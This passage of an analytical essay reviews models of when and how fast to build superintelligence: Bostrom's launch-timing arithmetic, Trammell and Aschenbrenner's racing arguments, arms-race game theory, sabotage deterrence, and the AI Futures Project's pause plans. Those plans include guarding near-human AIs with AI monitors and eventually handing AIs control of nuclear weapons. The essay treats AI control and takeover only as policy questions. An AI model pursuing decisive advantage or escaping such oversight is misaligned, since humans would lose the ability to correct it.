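The models so far assume researchers make steady progress on safety. Bostrom thinks they will learn much more once they have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects these gains to come quickly at first and then slow. In his scenarios, researchers cut the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, then 25 percent a year for another year, then 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that.

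With progress of that shape, it is better to reach the final stage early and pause there. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI is five years away, safety work before then cuts the risk by 5 percent a year, and the launch risk today is 20 percent. If people could speed up development as much as they liked, the best plan in Bostrom's model would be to skip the five years entirely, pause for 1.3 years with the finished system, and launch 3.7 years ahead of the default date. At his assumed rates, the pause would cut the risk from 20 percent to about 10 percent.

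The advice to hurry to the final stage and then pause depends on assumed rates of progress that nobody has measured. It also requires the developer to stop when it gets there. Bostrom finds a pause by a leading developer relatively attractive because it needs no new system of enforcement and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that any lead is only a few months. A developer that hurries to the final stage and cannot stop there has given up the earlier safety work without gaining anything in return.

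Tests can help decide when to end the pause. In one version of the model, nobody knows how risky the finished system is, and researchers test it each time they have cut the risk by another 20 percent. A system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Even these weak tests are useful. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, they lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, they shorten the pause by two years but leave the risk slightly higher. The benefit disappears if the people in charge would launch regardless of the results.

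Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Work might move to military projects or to less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. A temporary pause might also become permanent, because if the people who decide are always fairly young and healthy, each new group of them will prefer to wait a few more decades. He concludes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

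### When some of the danger remains

Bostrom's example assumes an exit, in which a successful launch reduces a person's yearly chance of death to 0.07 percent and AI poses no continuing danger. Someone who expects permanent management thinks that even after a successful launch, there will be some chance each year that people lose control of later systems or that somebody misuses them.

The paper does not calculate this case, but it is easy to do with the paper's formula. The table below adds a lasting AI hazard to the 0.07 percent and keeps everything else in the example the same. The last column uses the formula for choosing the best moment and assumes that safety work cuts the launch risk by 10 percent a year.

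| Lasting AI hazard per year | Life expectancy after success | Highest risk worth taking, compared with never launching | Highest risk worth taking, if people can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,400 years | 97% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 583 years | 93% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 175 years | 77% | 15% |
| 1% | 93 years | 57% | 11% |
| 2% | 48 years | 17% | 3% |
| 2.5% | 39 years | no risk | no risk |

A lasting hazard of half a percent a year takes away seven-eighths of the expected lifespan but leaves most of the case for launching, because 175 years is still much more than the 40 expected without a launch. At 2 percent a year, little of the case remains. At 2.5 percent, people would live slightly shorter lives after a successful launch than without one, so launching would not be worthwhile even if the launch itself carried no risk.

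The table assumes that AI poses no such danger if nobody launches, but existing systems may well be dangerous too. If the same 2 percent hazard applies with or without the launch, m0 rises to 4.5 percent and the limit compared with never launching rises from 17 percent back to 54 percent. Permanent danger therefore weakens the case for a gamble only if the gamble creates the danger or fails to remove it.

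The case for launching fails much sooner if the goal is humanity's survival. With Binder's background hazard of 0.1 percent a year in the same formulas, humanity can expect to last 1,000 years without a launch. It should wait until the launch risk falls to 1 percent if success would end all danger, or to 0.5 percent if success would remove only half the hazard. If success would replace the old hazard with an AI hazard of 0.1 percent a year, launching would not improve humanity's survival prospects, so no launch risk would be justified.

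If the lasting AI hazard is between 0.1 percent and about 2.4 percent a year, people who want to live longer and people who want humanity to last would reach opposite answers about whether to launch, even if they agreed on every number. At 0.5 percent, for example, a perfectly safe launch would raise the life expectancy of people now alive from 40 years to 175, but it would also cut humanity's expected future from 1,000 years to at most 200.

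The economist Charles Jones modelled AI as this kind of continuing hazard in a 2024 paper. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same extinction risk every year. The planner accepts a much larger total risk if the AI also makes people live longer. Nobody knows how large the lasting hazard would be, and a planner who is unsure whether an exit exists must also account for that uncertainty.

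### Future generations

Critics have objected most to Bostrom's exclusion of people who are not yet born. He told one critic that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting standpoint as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one part of a more complex ethical view and that it is worth finding out what each part implies. He had planned to analyse the impersonal standpoint too, but set it aside for future work that "might never get done". His 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be best from that standpoint if they lower existential risk.

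A second commenter objected that this standpoint should not guide society's decisions because, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's future for a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than everyone who might ever live. For instance, they spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for people alive now. The commenter agreed that people care less about future generations, but said this is very different from not minding if humanity goes extinct once everyone now alive has had a happy life.

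Even a modest concern for later generations greatly lengthens the wait before launch. Another commenter reran Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. With a launch risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. Expected life fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19 percent to about 6 percent. Someone who expects to live a thousand years might think that a small sacrifice for removing two-thirds of the chance of human extinction.

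### Consent and the missing alternatives

A heart patient decides whether to have an operation, but Olle Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper contains "not a word about consent". He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that most people have the preferences assumed in the model. He suspects that most would reject even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would think it absurd to be asked.

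When a commenter made a similar complaint, Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to analyse the options. The analysis can inform people regardless of who ought to choose. He also expected that "processes that are not morally optimal or maximally legitimate" would decide the matter in practice. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but his results show that the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch than the young and the healthy, so no single patient's interests could settle the date.

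Other critics say that better medicine might extend lives greatly without superintelligence, and one commenter complained that the paper never estimates how likely this is. Bostrom did write that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to postpone launching superintelligence for 50 years. In reply to a comment about freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later, he agreed that progress there or in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best waiting time, though he thought progress in longevity medicine had been slow.

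### Who gets the extra years

The model assumes that everyone gets 1,400 years of life. One commenter asked what would happen if only 3,000 billionaires did. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the highest risk worth taking, compared with never launching, would fall from 97 percent to about 1 in 80,000.

If the gains were split more evenly, with half the world receiving 1,400 years and the other half staying at 40, the average would be 720 years and the limit would still be 94 percent. But everyone in the second half would be risking their lives without gaining any extra years. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether the gamble is fair unless people know in advance how they will share the gains.

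Bostrom discusses inequality mainly as it affects timing. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch. He notes that citizens of the leading country and people who take part in a successful launch might gain more than others, but sets such questions aside. His argument that an early launch helps the worst off works only if they receive the treatment.

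### The misuse of 97 percent

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A commenter used this to describe a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. The simple model rates this the same as a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. The commenter argued that most people would find such a launch abhorrent, even though it is better for future generations than risking everyone's death, because some people survive.

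Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to say the simple model shows that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy would still rise at any risk up to that level, and the later models exist because it leaves so much out. He added that killing people at random may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected results are the same.

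Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which a writer lets a bold claim circulate and retreats to a modest one when challenged. When a commenter predicted that people would quote the paper this way, Bostrom agreed that it was plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying on message. Haggstrom also points out that launching immediately is sometimes optimal in the model even at a risk as high as 95 percent. In the basic model, this happens only if safety work makes no progress. If safety work cuts the risk by even a thousandth each year, the optimal wait is 17 years.

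## Racing to reach a stable endpoint sooner

Bostrom's patient has reason to wait while the surgeons improve the operation. Other writers think a society in danger should hurry, for two separate reasons. The exposure argument is that humanity faces less total risk if it gets through the dangerous period quickly, whoever is in front. The rivalry argument is that somebody will build superintelligence soon anyway, so the right country or company has to get there first. Advocates of speed often conflate the two, although they can support opposite policies. For example, an American who accepted only the exposure argument would welcome faster progress in China.

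Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued for both, the first of them with the economist Philip Trammell.

### Less time at each level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a model in which the yearly hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Cumulative risk is then the hazard at each level of technology multiplied by the time humanity spends there, added up over every level:

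cumulative risk = ∫ (hazard at level A) × (1 / speed at level A) dA

Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level of hazard, so it halves the cumulative risk. Suppose humanity faces a hazard of 0.1 percent a year for 30 years' worth of progress and 0.5 percent a year for another 20 years' worth, after which the danger is over. The cumulative risk is 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.13, which means a 12 percent chance of catastrophe. At twice the speed, the cumulative risk is 0.065 and the chance is about 6 percent. People living in the faster world might find this hard to believe, because they reach the more dangerous stage sooner. Over the first 20 years, they face a 3.9 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 2 percent in the slower world.

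Freezing technology at a risky level is the worst policy in this model, because the hazard continues forever and its cumulative total grows without limit. Going backwards doesn't help much either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924, when the hazard was perhaps much lower. People would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the following century again.

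The exposure argument for racing depends on the danger eventually ending. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain in the end however fast the world moves, though speed can change when it happens. A world that stays at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year lasts 1,000 years on average, while one that hurries to a technology with a permanent hazard of 1 percent a year lasts about 100. The argument therefore gives someone who expects to manage the danger permanently no reason to race, and may give them a reason to slow down.

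### Growing rich enough to be safe

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this first model gives no reason to expect the danger to end, which is also Thorstad's complaint about the time of perils, so they offer an economic reason. People in a poor society want more goods and will tolerate some danger to get them. In a rich society, another car or holiday adds little to anyone's life and people value staying alive more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. Risk first rises with technology and then falls as societies spend more on safety. They call this path an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the inverted U that economists have proposed for inequality and pollution.

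In the December 2024 version of the paper, a planner chooses the share x of potential consumption that society keeps, giving up the rest for safety. The hazard is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is the level of technology. In the simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling A doubles the hazard, and halving x cuts it to a quarter. If technology doubles, society can therefore keep its consumption unchanged, put the whole gain into safety, and face half the old hazard.

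Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they consume more, which economists measure as γ. Humanity has a chance of surviving for good only if γ is above 1, and common estimates put it there. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, which is too slow to keep the total hazard over all time finite. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level.

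The simulation starts in 1949, with a hazard that reaches 0.1 percent a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. Humanity's chance of surviving from today onward is about 65 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of these inputs to make the curve easy to see. They also point out that the planner, oddly, spends nothing on safety until the peak. Other versions of the hazard formula remove this feature.

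In the simulation, a sudden leap that skipped the next ten years of technological progress would raise the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. If a race produced the same leap but added a one-off risk of 1.1 percent, it would leave the chance of survival unchanged.

The curve also depends on someone acting like the planner. When Aschenbrenner posted an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, in 2019, Carl Shulman objected that fear of conquest can drive spending on war and dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". A rich country that feels threatened may buy weapons instead of safety. The 2024 version acknowledges that bad enough policy can overturn its result and warns against using the result to oppose regulation, since growth makes the world safer in the model largely by bringing severe regulation sooner.

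### Danger from development itself

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the yearly hazard from transition risk as proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. Jones's models of risky technology work this way, as in Russian roulette, where only the number of shots matters. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard, so the total doubles. If all the danger is transition risk, stopping development is safest.

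Good policy can favour speed even here. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens protects against every biological experiment under way, so the same spending covers more experiments when they run at the same time. Protective equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself doesn't have this advantage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula fits the wastewater case, but they call their treatment of transition risk "in no sense a thorough study".

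A world with both state risk and transition risk may have a best speed of progress. For example, a stretch of progress might take 20 years at today's pace, with a state hazard of 0.2 percent a year, a cumulative transition risk of 0.01 at that pace, and ζ equal to 2.

| Speed | State risk | Transition risk | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half today's | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.085 |
| Today's | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
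| Double | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Four times | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Eight times | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.085 |

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the least risk "is typically positive and may easily be high", and that below this rate, faster development brings both more consumption and less risk. Above it, more consumption comes with more risk. Someone who wants to go faster therefore has to show that the world is now below that rate.

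Readers have drawn very different lessons from it. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives, quotes the passage in which the best rate can be finite but still concludes that risk "is outrun". The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, cites the same work as evidence that growth can raise or lower the risk, depending on how it affects protection. Leigh thinks danger grows when hazardous capabilities outpace defences, so the risk depends on which technologies a society speeds up. His reading is the better one, and it applies directly to AI.

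### When safety keeps to the calendar

The result favouring speed in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model applies only when everything that affects the hazard speeds up together, but an AI race accelerates one technology. They also give a counterexample in which safety improves on a fixed schedule however fast technology moves.

The hazard in the counterexample is A × x. Here x stands for dangers that safety tools and policies have not yet removed, and it shrinks as 1/(1 + t)², whatever happens to A. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k. The hazard is therefore (1 + t)^(k − 2), which adds up to a finite total only if k is below 1. Take k = 0.5 for slow technology and k = 1.5 for fast technology, measure t in years, and scale the hazard so that it starts at 1 percent a year:

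| Technology | Yearly hazard after 99 years | Chance of catastrophe in 100 years | In 1,000 years | In 10,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen (k = 0) | 0.0001% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Slow (k = 0.5) | 0.001% | 1.8% | 1.9% | 2% | 2% |
| Fast (k = 1.5) | 0.1% | 17% | 46% | 86% | certain |

The fast world also becomes safer every year, and after a century its hazard is a tenth of what it was at the start. Although that trend would probably encourage observers, the hazard falls too slowly, and faster technology raises the chance of catastrophe from 2 percent to 100 percent. Freezing technology, which was fatal in the first model, is the safest choice in this one.

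AI resembles this counterexample if alignment research needs calendar time, and some of the work probably does. Researchers have to run a system for months to learn how it behaves over months, and more computing power rarely makes legislatures act faster. Gan's model of an AI company has a similar limit. In the model, safety knowledge grows with the share of computing power that the company gives to safety research, so adding computing power without raising that share doesn't speed it up.

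Under Gan's central estimates, a company that gives all its computing power to safety research halves the hazard about every 2.9 months. It needs nearly six halvings, or about 17 months, to bring the hazard from the most advanced system under a ceiling close to 1 percent a month. In Gan's version of the AI Futures Project's 18-month example, safety gets only 5 percent of the computing power. Suppose a company instead works on safety for up to a year first, then repeats the same 18 months of development and uses its spare computing power for more safety work. It can then cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than Gan's central estimate.

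AI may loosen the limit by doing safety research itself. If it sped up that research as much as everything else, the acceleration would be closer to balanced and the exposure argument would regain much of its strength. But a confident case for speed, like Bostrom's advice to hurry and then pause, relies on a rate of safety progress that nobody has measured.

### The right actor first

Aschenbrenner's other argument concerns rival states. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that superintelligence would let its owner make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed much of the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive,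 and that a lead of months might be enough. He thought the leader could even find and disable an enemy's nuclear forces.

If an authoritarian state won the race, it could use loyal AI police and soldiers to make its rule permanent. Anthropic also warns about authoritarian rivals. Aschenbrenner thought China could catch up by building more power plants and stealing American methods. He dismissed a safety treaty as fanciful because "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind", so either side could break the treaty and win before the other recovered.

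He wanted the United States and its allies to gain a healthy lead and then give up part of it for safety, for instance by pausing for six months during the most rapid progress. They would also use the lead to impose safety rules on everybody else, as he says America did with nuclear weapons. This strategy of racing in order to slow down later requires a large enough lead. Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, so a six-month pause would use up most or all of that lead.

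*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach) finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy have held up better than his forecasts about politics. His plan depends on the strict security response he expected, but commercial deals and looser export controls have taken its place.

### What a temporary lead is worth

How much extra risk a country should accept to come first depends on how long first place lasts. Suppose its leaders believe that a dominant rival would make every year half as good for their people, and that they discount the future by 1 percent a year. Racing adds a one-off chance of a catastrophe that destroys the whole future. If racing would certainly decide who dominates, and the dominance would last T years, the highest extra risk worth taking is

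0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.01 × T))

The last column is for a race that only improves the country's chance of coming first, from 50 to 80 percent.

| Length of dominance | Highest extra risk, if racing decides the winner | If racing raises the chance of winning from 50% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 50% | 17% |
| 20 years | 9% | 2.8% |
| 2 years | 1% | 0.3% |
| 6 months | 0.25% | 0.07% |

With these invented inputs, a permanent lead justifies about 50 times as much risk as a two-year lead. Other inputs give much the same pattern, because a catastrophe would destroy the country's whole future, while a temporary lead protects only a short part of it. So the rivalry argument works only if the leader can turn a brief advantage into a lasting one, which requires stopping a nuclear-armed rival from ever catching up.

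Aschenbrenner's nuclear precedent is discouraging. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years but did not prevent the Soviet Union, or later China, from building their own. The nonproliferation system has mostly restrained smaller powers. He would answer that superintelligence gives a much greater advantage than early atomic bombs did, and he may be right, but experts disagree. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, presents conflicting views on whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all or would mainly put destructive power within reach of more people.

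Leonard Dung and a co-author go further in *Against Racing to AGI*, arguing that racing is not in the interest of even the powers that might win. They say its supporters underestimate the risks, overestimate the gains and neglect the alternatives.

### Racing at an expected loss

Companies and governments are racing to build AGI, but they don't necessarily expect to gain from it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes how a race can continue without that expectation. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe. As the number of firms grows, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI is worse, on average, than not reaching it.

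Firms join the race because a catastrophe would hit them whether they took part or not. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 100 to the winner, that each firm loses 400 in a catastrophe, and that AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing one. Reaching AGI then has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50. But if other firms are certain to reach it anyway, a firm that stays out can expect −120, while one that joins with a one-in-five chance of winning can expect −106. Joining is therefore better unless the extra competition adds enough danger to outweigh the gain, as it would if the firm's entry raised the probability of catastrophe from 30 to 34 percent.

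With these numbers, each firm races only because the others do. If the others held back, it would prefer to hold back too, since 0 is better than −50. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains from defecting whatever the others do. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 reply to Aschenbrenner, rejects that comparison in its title. If firms race only because others do, trustworthy promises to hold back can stop the race. Dziuda and her colleagues find that when one firm credibly commits to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), an account of the paper from two of its authors' university. They also see merit in fewer firms and in a cautious public project that competes with private ones.

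They find that giving each firm more computing power always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because each has enough for both speed and safety, so a limit on chips could do harm.

The model is about firms, and nobody has tested it on the real industry. Tan's *The Suicide Region* studies a similar problem between states. Standard investment theory predicts that an investor facing great uncertainty will wait, yet the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this as a game in which each tries to move before the other. On either account, the race is poor evidence that any competitor has found an endpoint worth reaching.

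### Sabotage by the state that is behind

The discussion so far has assumed that the loser of the race accepts the result, but in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a losing state to attack before the race is over. A state's rivals have reason to sabotage its AI project because it might lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate them. They could degrade its training runs with covert cyberattacks or, in the extreme, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and his coauthors call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that the great powers are already in it.

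If this is right, the table above applies to the rival as well. By the same arithmetic that justified the race, a state that expected to be permanently dominated would accept up to a 50 percent risk of catastrophe to prevent it. Racing therefore becomes more dangerous the longer the winner's advantage is expected to last. Critch made a similar point about companies that plan a pivotal act.

Hendrycks and colleagues think such a standoff could be stable if states maintain it. To keep it stable, they want governments to tell each other clearly which actions would bring which response, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them. States would still compete in AI, but none would seek a "strategic monopoly", meaning enough power to cancel every other country's nuclear deterrent.

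The main objection is that a threat of sabotage works only if rivals notice the attempt in time. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can still retaliate from submarines. A bid for superintelligence looks much like ordinary AI research until late, and once it succeeds there may be nobody left who can retaliate. Aschenbrenner's view that breaking out is too easy counts against deterrence as much as against treaties. The threat could also backfire by encouraging the leader to hide its project and finish it quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues list surveillance of rival projects and agreement on thresholds among the "wicked problems", which have no final solution and need constant adjustment.

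Even successful deterrence would be a form of permanent management. If some state tried to break out every five years and its rivals missed one attempt in ten, the chance of a successful breakout would be about 2 percent a year, or about 63 percent over 50 years. Each attempt they caught could lead to war.

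## Slowing down first and crossing later

In the standoff Hendrycks and his coauthors describe, states restrain each other by threatening sabotage. The AI Futures Project would rather they agreed to slow down temporarily. Like the advocates of speed, it expects the danger to end once somebody builds a superintelligence that people can trust, but it thinks the world is about to attempt this many years too early. Thomas Larsen, one of the group's planners, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wants development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

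### Plan A and Plan B

*AI 2040* (2026) describes Plan A, the AI Futures Project's preferred course, through a story in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who helped write it, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the American government makes only good decisions in the story, while other governments behave as they normally would.

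The United States and China first declare their AI chips, pause new training runs and negotiate. Only a few companies design advanced chips and a few factories make them, so auditors can track each new chip from the factory. Sales records and the size of big data centres reveal most existing chips, and the planners estimate that inspectors would find 98.5 percent. Each country then moves its chips to data centres that the other can inspect. In the early 2030s companies start training stronger systems again, under a limit on capability that the two governments raise together. The companies must also publish their algorithms.

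In the mid-2030s development stops again, at systems about as capable as the most brilliant people. The planners don't assume that these systems are trustworthy, so they would keep them in guarded data centres, have AIs from other companies and countries watch them, and put them to work on alignment for up to ten years. Once people are "very certain" that AIs are fully aligned, they give the AIs final control over things like nuclear weapons, while human governments keep making everyday policy. This handover is meant to be the exit. Alexander reasons that cheating, broken treaties and nuclear war all come from people doing bad things, which an aligned AI could block. Once those risks are gone, he sees no hurry to build superintelligence, and would wait until 2100 if the AIs asked for that long.

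Before the handover, though, the planners have a few decades at most, whether or not anybody has solved alignment by then. They expect the treaty to collapse eventually, as the START nuclear treaties did after about thirty years. They also calculate that a secret project with the missing 1.5 percent of chips could win a decisive advantage in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms will eventually let a small laboratory train a dangerous system that no inspector could find. Alexander adds that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters remain possible in the meantime (Binder's background hazard).

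The planners also want a fallback if something goes wrong. *A short summary of AI 2040* describes a plan in which China would build its new data centres in Canada and America would build its own in Mongolia, each within easy reach of the other side's forces. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own chips before its rival could capture them, an arrangement the planners call "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

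China has to want such a deal. The planners think it would, because China is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, doubts this. It puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, robots, power plants and much else, so Chinese leaders may not believe they are about to lose. In a reply, the Plan A side concedes that this would weaken the argument about China, but says that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want a deal.

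If China refuses, the group falls back on Plan B. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It should resume only if negotiation fails and the Chinese government seems determined to race, and then as slowly as it can without losing, while also trying to slow China down. Plan B can therefore last only as long as the American lead, plus whatever delay America can impose on China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead, so by the group's own account Plan B would probably leave a lot of danger.

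### A treaty with no end date

The group's other option, Plan S, is a complete stop. It is modeled on the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) on MIRI's technical governance team. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and put runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision. Anyone with more than about 16 top-end chips, worth some $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

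The treaty would also ban research into better training methods. The computing power needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run small enough to need no supervision could match a forbidden one after a little over four years.

The agreement has "unlimited duration". A state could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its AI chips first. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them.

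Scher and colleagues intend the ban to last only until people can develop superintelligence safely, which they think may take decades, even though it looks like permanent management. They refer to superintelligence "when eventually developed". They start from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which predicts extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", and this leaves room for other techniques. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose institute produced the treaty, also want people to enhance human intelligence before they attempt alignment, so they appear to favour building superintelligence eventually. A ban can lack an end date because nobody knows when the work will be finished. An "unlimited duration" also doesn't guarantee that a treaty will last. The United States and the Soviet Union gave their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles the same term,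 and the United States withdrew in 2019.

Plans A and S therefore both lead to an exit. The AI Futures Project says the best versions of Plan S treat the deal as temporary and include preparations for development to resume after several years. The project would choose Plan S if the treaty were stable and stronger AIs added little to safety research. It chooses Plan A because it expects even a well-run stop to "plausibly collapse within a decade or so" and wants capable AIs to do much of the alignment work before then.

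Scher and colleagues accept that a sufficiently cautious developer might succeed with AI labour, but they call the attempt an irresponsible gamble because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and systems strong enough to solve it are more likely to be dangerous. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought people might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon, and would spend the extra decades enhancing human intelligence. A co-author of the scenario replied that a large rise in intelligence across the whole population was very unlikely even within 60 years, and that a few enhanced people might simply build superintelligence faster.

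### A ceiling and a deadline

Plan A works only if people can turn time into safety. Gan's model of pacing shows how much time they would need under given assumptions. A regulator in the model makes two promises. A *risk ceiling* caps the monthly hazard of catastrophe, and a *development deadline* caps how late any milestone in AI capability may arrive, so that a rival does not overtake. The hazard at any moment is

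(state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each addition of 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current system and of every later one.

In Gan's scenario, the most advanced system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month if nobody had done any safety research. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three leading companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Safety research therefore has to cut the hazard 57-fold, which means halving it about 5.8 times. At Gan's central estimate of the productivity of safety research, that takes 17 months of all-out work.

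The programme can last up to 30 months, which is 18 months of development at full speed plus the 12 months of delay that the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the central estimate, 30 months is too short, and the company cannot keep both promises under any policy. Even if productivity is higher than that, the company cannot spend all 30 months on safety, because it also has to develop the system.

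Gan's solution is *learn-then-replay*, in which the company does only safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so after a year the company has four times as much. Development that would have taken half its computing power now takes an eighth, and the other seven-eighths can go to safety research.

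This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the central estimate. Gan calls this minimum the productivity bound, and a regulator who adopts the policy must be able to rule out anything below it. If the central estimate is right, the policy leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. At the bound, it leaves an 8 percent chance.

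Customers would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. The percentage is this low because the fifth year's services are worth far more than the first year's. Customers would still get nothing for 30 months, and the model leaves out how a company would survive that. If the regulator knew enough to rule out anything below the central estimate, it could require just 7.5 months of learning. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of the value of five years of services, or about half the value of two years of services, and the chance of catastrophe would again be 8 percent.

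These results rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. The group supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent and the one year a rival would need to catch up. Gan then took its guess that a strict safety regime would reduce the risk to 40 percent, treated that regime as a 12-month pause, and calculated how productive safety research would have to be to achieve that reduction. By this calculation, a month of research at a company's usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, but nobody has observed such an effect. The model also assumes that early safety knowledge remains fully useful for later systems. If half of it became useless as capability rose, learn-then-replay would need research to be slightly more productive than the central estimate.

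Gan's main scenario also assumes an exit. It counts danger only until AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything, since such an AI, still under control, could for example help align its successors. The 8 percent therefore covers only the risk up to that point. Someone who expects to manage the danger permanently would have to add a residual hazard for every year afterwards.

### When delay adds danger

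Delay alone raises the risk of catastrophe, because it adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard, the model's form of transition risk, unchanged. If development takes 18 months, with a state hazard of 0.2 percent a month and a total step hazard of 0.10, the cumulative risk is 0.136, which gives a 12.7 percent chance of catastrophe. If development takes twice as long and nobody learns anything, the cumulative risk rises to 0.172 and the chance of catastrophe to 15.8 percent. If safety work during the longer period halves both hazards on average, the chance falls to 8.2 percent.

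How people use the delay therefore matters more than its length. Gan compares several rules, each set to use one year of the lead over a rival. The chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and the table shows by how many percentage points each rule lowers it.

| Rule | Central estimate | Safety research a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for safety and for customers | 58.6 | 15.3 |
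| Pause, with freed computing power going to safety | 54.8 | 20.8 |
| Pause, with all computing power going to customers | 12.3 | 6.4 |
| Monthly risk ceiling, slowing only when the hazard reaches it | 10.5 | rises by 24.5 |
| Delay before new models can help with AI research | 6.8 | rises by 12.1 |

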